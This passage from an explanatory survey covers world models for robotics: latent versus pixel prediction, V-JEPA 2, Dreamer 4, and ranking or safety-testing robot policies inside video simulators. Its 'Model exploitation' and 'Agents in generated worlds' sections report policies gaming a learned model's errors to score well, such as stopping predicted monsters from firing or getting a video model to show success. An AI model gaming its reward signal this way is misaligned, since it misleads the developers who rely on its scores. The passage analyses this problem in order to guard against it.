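$$\big\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar E(y)) \big\rVert_1.$$

Here $x$ is the clip with gaps, $y$ is the complete clip and $\Delta$ marks the gaps. $E$ is the first encoder, $\bar E$ the second and $P$ the predictor. If nothing in the rest of the clip shows how a leaf will flutter, the encoder can lower the error by leaving the flutter out of its representation.

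A JEPA could lower its prediction error further by having both encoders give every block the same list of numbers. The predictor would then always be right, but the model would be useless because the numbers would carry no information about the video. Researchers call this *collapse*. It can't happen to a model that predicts recorded pixels, because those targets are fixed, whereas a JEPA produces its own.

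To avoid collapse, V-JEPA 2 uses a "stop-gradient" operation, sg, which prevents training from adjusting the second encoder to make its output easier to predict. Instead, the second encoder's weights slowly follow those of the first, as a moving average. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that theorists don't fully understand why, since the procedure doesn't in general minimize any well-defined objective.

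Some developers use an encoder that was trained earlier and keep it frozen. It then can't collapse, but the model can't represent anything that the frozen encoder leaves out. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together and adds a penalty for collapse:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term compares the encoding of the next frame, $z_{t+1}$, with the prediction made from the current frame and action, $\hat z_{t+1}$. The second measures how far a batch of encodings, $Z$, departs from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. The program projects the encodings onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the points on each line form a bell curve. A collapsed encoder would map every frame to the same point, producing a spike on every line and a large penalty. The weight $\lambda$ is the only setting that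 needs tuning.

### V-JEPA 2 against a video generator

Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2's billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The predictor for V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that takes robot commands, needed less than 62 hours of robot video. The recordings showed a person steering a robot arm at a table, not always successfully, and included no rewards or task labels. Dianjing, the converted video generator, needed about 65 hours, so the two approaches seem to need similarly little robot video.

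V-JEPA 2's encoding of a frame is larger than the frame itself, so it isn't compressed in the ordinary sense. A colour frame of 256 by 256 pixels consists of about 197,000 numbers, and its encoding consists of about 360,000. If the encoding lacks some detail, that is because training didn't reward keeping it, rather than for lack of room.

To control a real robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC searches in several rounds for the movement whose result has a predicted encoding closest to that of a goal picture. The arm makes that movement, and the search starts again from the next camera frame.

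Assran and colleagues compared this with Cosmos, a seven-billion-parameter video generator, which they trained further on the same robot recordings so that it would accept commands. Both systems ran on one graphics card and controlled an arm in a lab that didn't appear in the training data.

| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Movements tried in each round of the search | 80 | 800 |
| Planning time for one movement | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
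| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |

Both searches ran for ten rounds, so Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds to evaluate each movement and V-JEPA 2-AC took about 0.002 seconds. That makes V-JEPA 2-AC about 150 times faster. At Cosmos's speed, picking up an object and placing it takes more than an hour.

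The success rates are harder to interpret. Each comes from ten trials, and V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup more often than it grasped it in a separate test, even though placing requires grasping, so a difference of 20 points means little. The gap between eight successes and none is too wide to be chance. But V-JEPA 2-AC could consider ten times as many movements, and its own developers ran the comparison. As far as they knew, this was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so a team with more experience of Cosmos might have got better results from it.

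The experiment also didn't compare latents with pixels, because Cosmos is a latent diffusion model and the search program measured the distance to the goal in Cosmos's latent space. Cosmos's latents differ from the other model's in that a decoder must be able to rebuild the picture from them. But the models also differ in size, pretraining data and computation per prediction, so the experiment can't show how much the freedom to drop detail contributed to the result.

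### Surprise at impossible events

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) compared latent and pixel prediction more directly, though without actions. Like IntPhys 2, its test contrasts possible events with impossible ones, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. A model's "surprise" was the difference between its prediction and what the video then showed. The model passed if its surprise was greater for the impossible video in a pair.

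V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, was right for 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Guessing gives 50% on each. On a private IntPhys test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as human raters for every property tested. VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks.

This is good evidence that predicting latents can teach a model that objects persist, but weaker evidence that predicting pixels can't. VideoMAEv2 was the only pixel predictor tested, it had trained on different data, and it is not a modern video generator. Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out that pixel predictors can learn intuitive physics. They also found that V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions, which they attribute mainly to its low frame rate. Video generators also do poorly on collisions.

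LeWorldModel shows that a latent predictor can work with only 15 million parameters. It turns each frame into 192 numbers and trains on one graphics card in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat two other latent predictors, PLDM and DINO-WM, at pushing a block into position and at steering a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube in 3D, and both beat LeWorldModel at the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the two-room world is too simple for its encoded frames to match the bell-shaped distribution that the training penalty pushes them toward.

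The paper's headline result is planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. DINO-WM also predicts latents, so the speedup isn't evidence about how predicting latents compares with predicting pixels.

Probes recovered the block's position and angle from the 192 numbers almost perfectly, although neither was a training target. In a surprise test, Maes and colleagues made objects jump to a random place or suddenly change colour. The jumps raised the model's surprise significantly in all three environments tested, while the colour changes had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. A weaker response to colour suits a robot that pushes blocks, but would be dangerous in a car that has to notice when a traffic light changes.

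### The case for keeping pixels

V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of video without predicting pixels, so the large supply of video, which defenders of video generators often cite, doesn't settle whether a world model has to predict them. The better argument for predicting pixels is that recorded pixels provide a fixed target that can't collapse, and that learning from them seems to keep improving with scale. Another speaker at the Mila workshop, according to aadimnepal, trained action-controllable video models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters on about 10 million videos and found that the error kept falling. But as the ball example shows, the error can fall because the model is getting better at predicting the leaves, so this result doesn't answer LeCun's objection.

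Strong pretrained video generators already exist, which also gives robotics teams a practical reason to use them. animajumdar (2026) writes in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* that video models built on the progress in video generation and dominated world modelling in robotics in early 2026.

Pixels also let people check a prediction. Anyone can see in a predicted video that the gripper has missed the cup, but nobody can see that by reading a list of 192 numbers. Developers can train a decoder afterwards to draw what a latent contains, as Maes and colleagues did, and LeCun has no objection to this as a visual aid. However, the decoder may add detail that the latent lacks. In LeWorldModel's decoded predictions of the cube task, the scene layout was right but the gripper angle sometimes wasn't. Frames are also a common format for other software. A robot policy that takes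 camera images can act inside a video model without retraining, but it would need retraining to use V-JEPA 2's encodings.

Since many video generators already predict latents, the real disagreement is about what training requires those latents to contain.

| What the model learns to predict | What it can leave out | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, or latents that a decoder can turn back into pixels | Only detail that the decoder can do without | GameNGen, Cosmos |
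| Representations that it learns for itself | Whatever is hard to predict | V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel |
| Rewards and values | Whatever doesn't affect the task | MuZero |

The middle row carries a risk that LeCun's example of the leaves doesn't show. A JEPA's training objective doesn't distinguish an unpredictable leaf from an unpredictable child, so the model could leave both out of its representation.

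A model that predicts in latent space can also average over outcomes. If the robot can't tell whether the cup it is pushing is full, the prediction with the lowest squared error is an average of the encodings for the two outcomes, which may not match any possible outcome. LeCun's 2024 formula has a latent variable for such cases, and according to the workshop notes he also suggests using a diffusion model as the predictor. But V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel make only one prediction for each action.

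Latent predictors have also been shown to work only on narrow tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC moves one type of robot arm over a table, by at most about 13 cm at a time. To pick up and place an object, it needed extra pictures of the intermediate stages, and Assran and colleagues manually tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. Genie 3 accepts a much wider variety of scenes than these experiments cover, although it may not predict them correctly. LeCun is also a co-author of all three JEPA papers discussed here, so independent tests would be valuable.

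### A model inside a policy

A world model in the narrow sense can take any form and need not be a separate part of the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any sufficiently general agent must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if its only outputs are actions.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
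- The agent sees the full state and has a deterministic policy, so it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent can pursue any goal that consists of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, or of a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

Someone who observes only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then work out every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

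$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent presses one of two buttons, then pushes the door 100 times. If it pressed the left button, it wins if the door opens at most $k$ times, and if it pressed the right button, it wins if the door opens more than $k$ times. A capable agent presses the right button when $k$ is 10 and the left button when $k$ is 50. It switches when $k$ is around 30, so the experimenter can estimate the door's probability of opening from the switching point. For an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals with $\delta = 0.1$, the error for this door is at most 7 percentage points according to the formula.

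No real robot succeeds at every goal, but that may not matter much. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Planning ahead does matter, because a second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only goals for the very next step need not contain any model.

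The result requires the agent to see the full state, so it doesn't cover a robot whose camera can't show whether a cup is full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, though random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

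The theorem counts against the idea that a world model must produce pictures, but it doesn't favour JEPAs, since it applies to any architecture. It also makes "world model" harder to define. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world, which makes Ha and Schmidhuber's distinction between the model and the controller less clear. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The method recovers a transition only from goals that depend on it, so an agent that never has to do anything about leaves may contain no model of them.

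## Planning, training and testing inside a video model

Older world models, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's for Doom, were built to help an agent act. Researchers can test whether an action-controllable video model does the same by connecting it to an agent and measuring how well the agent performs in the real environment.

For the robot with the cup, there are three ways to use such a model:

- In *planning*, the robot considers several pushes and the model generates a video of each result. The robot makes the push whose video ends with the cup closest to the mark, takes a new camera frame and starts again.
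- In *training*, a policy practises on rollouts. It receives a generated frame, chooses a push and receives the next generated frame, and a training program makes the choices that led to reward more likely.
- In *ranking*, developers have several finished policies and want to know which is best. They let each one act inside the model, count the successes and compare.

Planning is fairly forgiving of model errors, because the model only has to rank a few actions correctly and a real frame corrects it after every move. Testing policies to rank them needs longer rollouts, but errors that affect all policies equally don't change the ranking. Training is the most demanding, because the program searches a huge number of behaviours for those that score best in the model, and some may score well only because the model is wrong.

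### Choosing among predicted futures

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, tested about ten image and video generators as planning aids. The agent goes through the same cycle whichever generator it uses:

1. A proposer, such as a vision-language model, suggests several action sequences.
2. A program converts each sequence into an input that the generator accepts, which may be a text prompt, a camera path or a list of commands.
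3. The generator predicts what the agent would see during each sequence.
4. A scorer compares the predictions with the goal and picks the best sequence.
5. The agent carries out all or part of that sequence, and the cycle restarts from what it actually sees.

The agent worked in four simulated environments. In the first, it had to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from an odd angle. In the second, it had to find the spot where a given picture was taken. In the third, it explored a building to answer questions such as where something was, and in the fourth it controlled a robot arm. The table shows the main results with a vision-language model as the proposer. The last column covers generators that Zhang and colleagues trained further on recordings of actions and observations from the same simulators.

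| Task | No world model | Best generator as released | Best after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an object (success, %) | 50.27 | 64.79 | 62.61 |
| Find a viewpoint (success, %) | 35.42 | 43.05 | 46.53 |
| Answer questions (score) | 45.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Control a robot arm (success, %) | 44.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The generators helped most in the first two tasks, where the agent moves through a scene and nothing in the scene has to react. Part of the gain in the first task may not come from planning, because the agent also uses the generated views as evidence when it names the object. The robot arm's success rate rose by two percentage points, or four more successes in 200 attempts, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the generators simulate contact and the arm's movement poorly, which fits the earlier evidence on physics and on reactions to actions.

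Zhang and colleagues also conclude that control matters more than visual quality. They rated picture quality with two programs trained to match human preferences, and measured control by how closely the predicted views matched the real ones after the same actions. Success in identifying objects rose with control, while good-looking pictures did not guarantee it. This finding is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the measure of control is really a measure of correct prediction. The highest score for identifying objects, 64.79, goes against the pattern. It came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that took text prompts and had no further training on actions.

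More action data helped steadily but slowly. As the number of training examples grew from 400 to 80,000, Wan 2.1's success rate at identifying objects rose from 60.25% to 63.34%, and the much smaller Stable Video Diffusion's rose from 56.80% to 60.98%. Wan 2.2, which was originally trained on far more web video, did about as well as Wan 2.1 after 40,000 examples. For this task, training on a modest set of recordings with actions helped more than switching to a newer generator.

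More computation at run time also helped. Raising the average number of predicted futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased the agent's success rate with Stable Video Diffusion from 53.36% to 60.98%, a larger gain than the 200-fold increase in data brought. But this extra computation takes a long time on a robot, as in the comparison with V-JEPA 2, where Cosmos needed four minutes per movement.

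*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) argues against using such results to decide what counts as a world model. It treats usefulness in a closed loop as a separate capability, since a weather emulator can simulate the weather well without containing a planner. An agent can also fail because of a poor search or a badly chosen reward, even when the model predicts correctly. The robot-arm results support this. The further-trained version of Stable Video Diffusion raised success by 2 points with the vision-language model as proposer, but from 24.0% to 44.7% with a weaker proposer. A small gain may therefore mean that the agent didn't need the predictions much. A large gain is easier to interpret, because predictions unrelated to the effects of actions would not keep improving an agent's choices.

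### Diamonds from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the closest modern equivalent of the Doom experiment, Dreamer 4, which was trained to find diamonds in Minecraft. A player has to collect wood, make better and better tools, and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to learn all this from recordings, without playing the game during training.

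Its world model is itself an action-controllable video model. It compresses frames into latents, denoises the next frame's latents in four steps and runs at 21 frames a second on one graphics card. Training had three phases:

1. The model learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded play, with the players' actions as input.
2. The same network learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a certain tool. The rewards came from a log of events in the recordings.
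3. The policy practised inside the model. Each rollout started from a recorded moment, the network predicted the frames and rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusted the policy. The video predictor stayed fixed.

Hafner and colleagues then let the agent play 1,000 one-hour games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. No earlier agent had found diamonds after learning only from recordings.

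Seven games are too few to say much about the diamond. The iron pickaxe is better evidence, because an agent that started from Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, and copied the players' actions made one in only 11% of games. That agent differed from Dreamer 4 in several ways, but Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with its own policy from before the third phase. Practice inside the model made Dreamer 4 more successful and faster, with larger gains for the harder items. However, Dreamer 4 was given the order of the tasks in a fixed list.

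This result shows that, for at least one game, a generator of this type can do what earlier world models were used for, but it doesn't extend to every model with an action input. Hafner and colleagues write that controllable video models such as Genie 3 still have difficulty reproducing the exact physics of object interactions, which makes them less useful for training agents.

### Playing Minecraft in four models

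Hafner and colleagues tested how well such models predict interactions by having a human player attempt 16 tasks inside them. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back. The player saw only generated frames.

| Model | Length of context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis, large version | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
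| Oasis, small version | 1.6 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 1.0 second | 0 of 16 |

The large Oasis model could simulate placing a torch or opening a door. When the player began to build a wall, the model soon added large structures that the player had not built. In recordings, a few blocks in a row are usually followed by more, so this looks like the same error as GameNGen's phantom enemies. Dreamer 4 placed the blocks where the player put them, but items in its inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

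This is a better test than watching clips, because the player chose actions for a purpose and needed them to have the right effect. But its developers picked only tasks that should succeed, so a model in which every attempt succeeds would do very well. To detect the bias toward success that WorldEcho found in robot models, the player would also have to try things that should fail, such as mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe.

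In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues tested how much of the training video needs recorded actions. They removed the actions from most of the 2,541 hours and compared the results with training on all the actions and on none. With actions for 100 hours, the model achieved 85% of the gain from using all the actions instead of none on one measure of picture accuracy, and all of the gain on another. With actions for 10 hours, it achieved 53% and 75%.

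They also trained a model with actions only for the ordinary Minecraft landscape. Its training video of the game's two other regions, which have different colours, blocks and items, had no actions. The model still reached 76% and 80% of the gain there. This is good evidence that a model can learn most of its dynamics from plain video and needs actions mainly to connect the controls. However, the two regions have the same game rules and controls as the ordinary landscape, so extending the model to them is a much smaller step than going from films of people to a robot.

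### Agents in generated worlds

Google DeepMind has already put an agent, SIMA 2, into Genie's worlds. SIMA 2 runs on a version of Gemini, receives video frames and outputs key presses and mouse movements, so it can act in Genie 3 as it would in an ordinary game. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent learned from several commercial games and could then act in photorealistic Genie worlds it had never encountered.

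SIMA 2 can keep learning without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task, the agent attempts it, another Gemini model scores the attempt, and the agent trains on its own experience. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this also worked in newly created Genie environments.

The evidence for Genie as a training ground is weaker than for Dreamer 4. The SIMA Team measured its agent's performance in two unfamiliar games, Minecraft and ASKA, but assessed its behaviour in a range of Genie worlds only qualitatively. Acting sensibly in Genie shows that the agent's skills carry over to new pictures. To show that training in Genie builds skills, researchers would have to train an agent there and find that it improved elsewhere, because an agent that improves only inside Genie may have learned how to get the video model to generate pictures of success.

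*World-Gymnast* (2026) trained a robot policy by reinforcement learning inside WorldGym, an action-controllable video model trained on robot recordings. A vision-language model assessed whether the policy had completed the instructed task in each rollout of up to 40 steps. The researchers then tested the policy on real robot arms. On the Bridge setup, a standard arrangement of a small arm and household objects, it did better than a policy trained by supervised learning on expert demonstrations. So a policy can learn something useful about real objects from generated video, despite the errors in it.

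*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) turns this into a standard test. It trains policies by the same procedure inside different world models, then runs the policies in the simulator that supplied the original data. Only improvement that carries over to that simulator counts in a world model's favor.

### Ranking policies without running them

Ranking policies inside a video model appeals to robotics companies because real trials are slow. Someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, for example by putting a cup back, and comparing several policies on dozens of tasks takes thousands of attempts. In a video model, a policy's estimated success rate is the share of its rollouts that a judge counts as successes.

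Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, checked this method against LIBERO, a robot simulator where they could measure the true success rates. The policy was OpenVLA, a network that turns camera pictures and an instruction into robot commands. The world model's training data included some of OpenVLA's own attempts. The researchers then added random noise to OpenVLA's commands to produce behaviour unlike that in the training data.

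| Policy and tasks | True success rate | Rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| A little noise, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| More noise, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Heavy noise, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Success rates estimated in the world model were too low for the familiar policy and far too high for the noisy ones. Quevedo and colleagues explain the overestimates by saying that the model is more likely to generate false successes when the actions are unlike its training data. GPT-4o, which judged the videos, is a less likely cause, since it rarely labeled failures as successes in either real or simulated videos.

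Quevedo and colleagues stress that the rankings survived, which is true within each group but doubtful between the groups. The four kinds of task come out in the right order, and so do the three levels of noise. But if the four kinds of task count equally, OpenVLA without noise averages 0.42 in the world model, below the 0.50 of the slightly noisy version. In LIBERO, the version without noise succeeds about two thirds of the time and the slightly noisy one only 9% of the time. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the reversal could be chance, but the world model clearly failed to show how much worse the noisy policy was.

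*WorldGym*, the later version of the work by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, used real robot policies and start frames from real robots. It reports that success in the model correlated highly with success in reality, and that the model correctly ranked different versions, sizes and training stages of a policy. The Papernotes summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78. Realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

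### Gemini's robots in a Veo simulator

The most thorough comparison with real trials is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict four camera views at once from the robot's commanded positions, then compared its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots.

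The first test covered eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The simulator predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, but it ranked the policies accurately.

To measure the ranking, Choromanski and colleagues used the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

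$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; \big|R_i - R_j\big| \cdot \mathbb 1[\text{simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $\mathbb 1[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the simulator predicts 40%, 45% and 10%. It ranks the first two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.10, so the MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. Swapping the first and third would raise the MMRV far more, as it should, since a developer who picked the wrong one of those two would end up with a much less successful policy.

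In the second test, an image editor added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. Another version of Veo generated the other three camera views, and the policy acted in the altered scene. Choromanski and colleagues then built the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

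That correlation is rough because it covers one policy under only a handful of conditions. The simulator was also less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because they all did badly and differed little. But the videos showed why the best policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it moved toward a banana instead, an object from its training data. A developer can use that finding to improve the policy, for example by collecting more recordings with unusual objects.

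### What a high correlation leaves out

Later figures are higher. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 between eight policies' real results and their success in the company's own model, GWM-1. This figure is based on more than 16,000 human ratings of 1,450 rollouts. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports 0.989, also for eight policies, based on 4,188 rollouts judged by a vision-language model. Both used real results from RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies.

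These numbers do not show that the newer models are several times better than WorldGym, because eight averages, each over many tasks, will correlate strongly with real results if some policies are clearly better than others. That can happen even when the model is often wrong about which tasks a policy will fail. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (October 2026) repeated the WorldGym test with three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models. It calculated agreement with real robots across all 51 combinations of policy and task, and also across the tasks for each policy separately. The separate calculation is a better test because a model could do well on the combined one just by scoring the best policy highest.

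A correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated success rates are accurate. If a simulator cut every success rate in half, its results would still correlate perfectly with the real ones. A correlation is enough for choosing between two policies, but a company that wants to know whether its robot drops fewer than one cup in a hundred needs the actual rate.

The choice of policies also matters. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that gets into new situations. OpenVLA with noise is an example of this. Developers can reduce the problem by including failed and unusual attempts in the tests. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) does this with a benchmark that contains both human-operated and policy-operated recordings. Based on more than 324,000 rollouts in seven world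 models, it reports that a model's reliability as an evaluator depends on factors including its training data, its memory and how it receives actions. The paper's own model, trained on over 12,000 hours of data, beat strong rivals by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement.

### Looking for dangerous behaviour

Unlike ranking, which needs many ordinary trials, safety testing needs unusual ones that would be dangerous to run with real people and knives. Choromanski and colleagues used their simulator to search for safety failures. A program generated table scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only cases in which the danger depended on both the image and the request.

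In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. When the researchers set up both scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way.

The simulator can therefore find real hazards, and a false alarm only leads to an extra check with props. A missed hazard is worse, and the examples don't show how many the simulator misses. The videos last eight seconds, and Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects is still a weakness. In one rollout, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. If the model gets the contact wrong, a robot might damage the laptop's screen in reality but not in the video.

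Driving is the best-known commercial case. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which it built by training Genie 3 further on driving (Waymo, 2026). The model generates camera pictures and lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars make with lasers. Engineers can control it by setting the car's path, placing other road users and deciding how they behave, or describing a change, such as snow, in words. In Waymo's example simulations, the car meets a tornado, an elephant and a vehicle going the wrong way. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the company expects the model to help it expand to more markets.

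Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no accuracy figures. It doesn't report how often the generated lidar matches real lidar, or whether driving software that does better in the model also does better on the road. Waymo may well have made these comparisons internally. The announcement mentions billions of miles in virtual worlds, but that figure is for Waymo's simulations in general. The public information is enough to conclude that Waymo finds the model useful, but not to judge how accurate it is.

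The accuracy Waymo needs depends on what it wants to find out. To test whether the car's software recognizes an elephant, Waymo needs a picture that looks enough like an elephant and distances that fit. Waymo also wants to know whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. That depends on what the other driver would have done, and recordings can mislead a model about this, as in the example of the hidden traffic jam. Engineers can set the other driver's behaviour, but then the answer depends on their assumption. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a system in which OmniDreams generates only what the sensors receive, while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and the physics.

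### Objective mismatch

Training reduces a video model's prediction error, but its user wants better decisions. Researchers call this gap *objective mismatch*. One cause, shown earlier with the ball in front of a hedge, is that pixel error counts every leaf. The mismatch remains even if the model predicts only what matters for the decision.

Suppose a short push brings the cup to the mark 60% of the time and a long push 50% of the time. Model A predicts 40% and 30%, so it is off by 20 points for both. Model B predicts 54% and 56%, so it is off by 6 points for both. A robot that relies on model A will choose the short push, which is better. Model B's errors are smaller, but they go in opposite directions, so a robot that relies on it will choose the long push. The Veo simulator is closer to model A, since it underrated all the policies but still ranked them well.

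More training eventually reduces the mismatch, because a model without errors would rank everything correctly. But developers compare imperfect models, and the one with the lower prediction error may not be the more useful one. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a model preserves rankings, estimates values correctly and leads to reliable decisions.

Two benchmarks from 2026 apply this to robot models. *WorldArena* (2026) scores how the videos look, using automatic measures and human ratings. It also tests how well each model produces training data for policies, evaluates policies and plans actions. Hou and colleagues cite it as evidence of a gap between visual realism and usefulness to a robot. Most earlier benchmarks could hardly have revealed this gap because they either treated world models purely as video generators or tested only one use.

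*RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests whether a robot could complete a task by following the movements in a predicted video. The model receives a picture and a task and generates a video of a hand or a robot doing the task. Software reconstructs the movements, converts them into robot commands and runs them in a simulated copy of the scene. If the cup in the video drifts a few centimetres into the gripper's grasp, many viewers would not notice, but the gripper in the simulator would miss the cup.

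A failure in this test can also come from the conversion, for instance if the software misjudges the position of a finger. Because the model receives a task description instead of commands, RoboWM-Bench tests whether the video is a workable plan more than whether the model can simulate given actions. A success doesn't show what the model would predict for a bad plan.

### Model exploitation

Objective mismatch becomes worse when a procedure exploits the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did this when it learned movements that stopped monsters from firing in the model's predictions. Any procedure that picks the highest predicted score tends to exploit errors in this way, because it favors cases in which the prediction is too high.

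A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Suppose every plan open to a robot really succeeds 20% of the time, and the model's estimates miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The robot picks the plan with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chosen plan will look this good on average:

| Plans compared | Predicted success of the chosen plan | Real success |
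|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 45% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 20% |

In this example, extra search adds only false confidence. In practice, some plans are better than others, so searching helps until the differences between the remaining plans are smaller than the model's errors. World-in-World stayed in the helpful range, using at most about a dozen predicted futures per episode. Reinforcement learning searches much further because it repeatedly adjusts the policy towards whatever earns reward in the model.

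Current video models also sometimes make unfamiliar actions look more successful than they really are, as happened in the tests of WorldGym's first version and in WorldEcho. This is dangerous when a policy trains inside such a model, because the training can reward it for taking unfamiliar actions.

Dreamer 4 has two defences against this. The training program penalizes the policy for moving far from the behaviour it learned from human players, so the policy mostly stays where the model has data. But a policy that has to stay close to human play can't discover a very different strategy, even a good one. To keep the predictions from becoming too optimistic, Hafner and colleagues also train the video predictor on an ordinary sample of the recordings, while the policy learns from moments in which players achieved something.

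Ranking stays safe from exploitation only as long as developers don't use it too often, even though the policies are finished before they enter the model. A team that tries a thousand versions of a policy in the simulator and keeps the best one is running a search like the one in the table, and should test the winner on a real robot before believing its score. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* says that a simulator may misrank a controller that exploits an error in the simulator.

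### Video and actions from one model

So far the policy has chosen the actions and the video model has predicted the results. A *world action model* predicts both together. Given the history $h$ and an instruction $l$, it learns the joint probability of the next actions $a$ and the frames $o'$ that go with them. There are two ways to split that probability:

$$p(o', a \mid h, l) \;=\; p(a \mid h, l)\; p(o' \mid h, a, l) \;=\; p(o' \mid h, l)\; p(a \mid h, o', l)$$

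In the first split, a policy chooses the actions and a world model predicts their result. In the second, a video generator produces a video of the robot doing the task, and an *inverse dynamics model* infers the actions that would produce that video. The two are mathematically the same, so the line between generator and planner depends on the order in which engineers compute the actions and the video.

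*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (Li, Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the second split, with two separate networks. The video model is the planner, and it generates different futures from the same camera frames when given different instructions. The inverse dynamics model builds on a Jacobian, a matrix that relates small joint movements to the motion they cause. This model needed less data to reach a given accuracy than networks without this structure, and the advantage grew with the number of joints and other parts to control.

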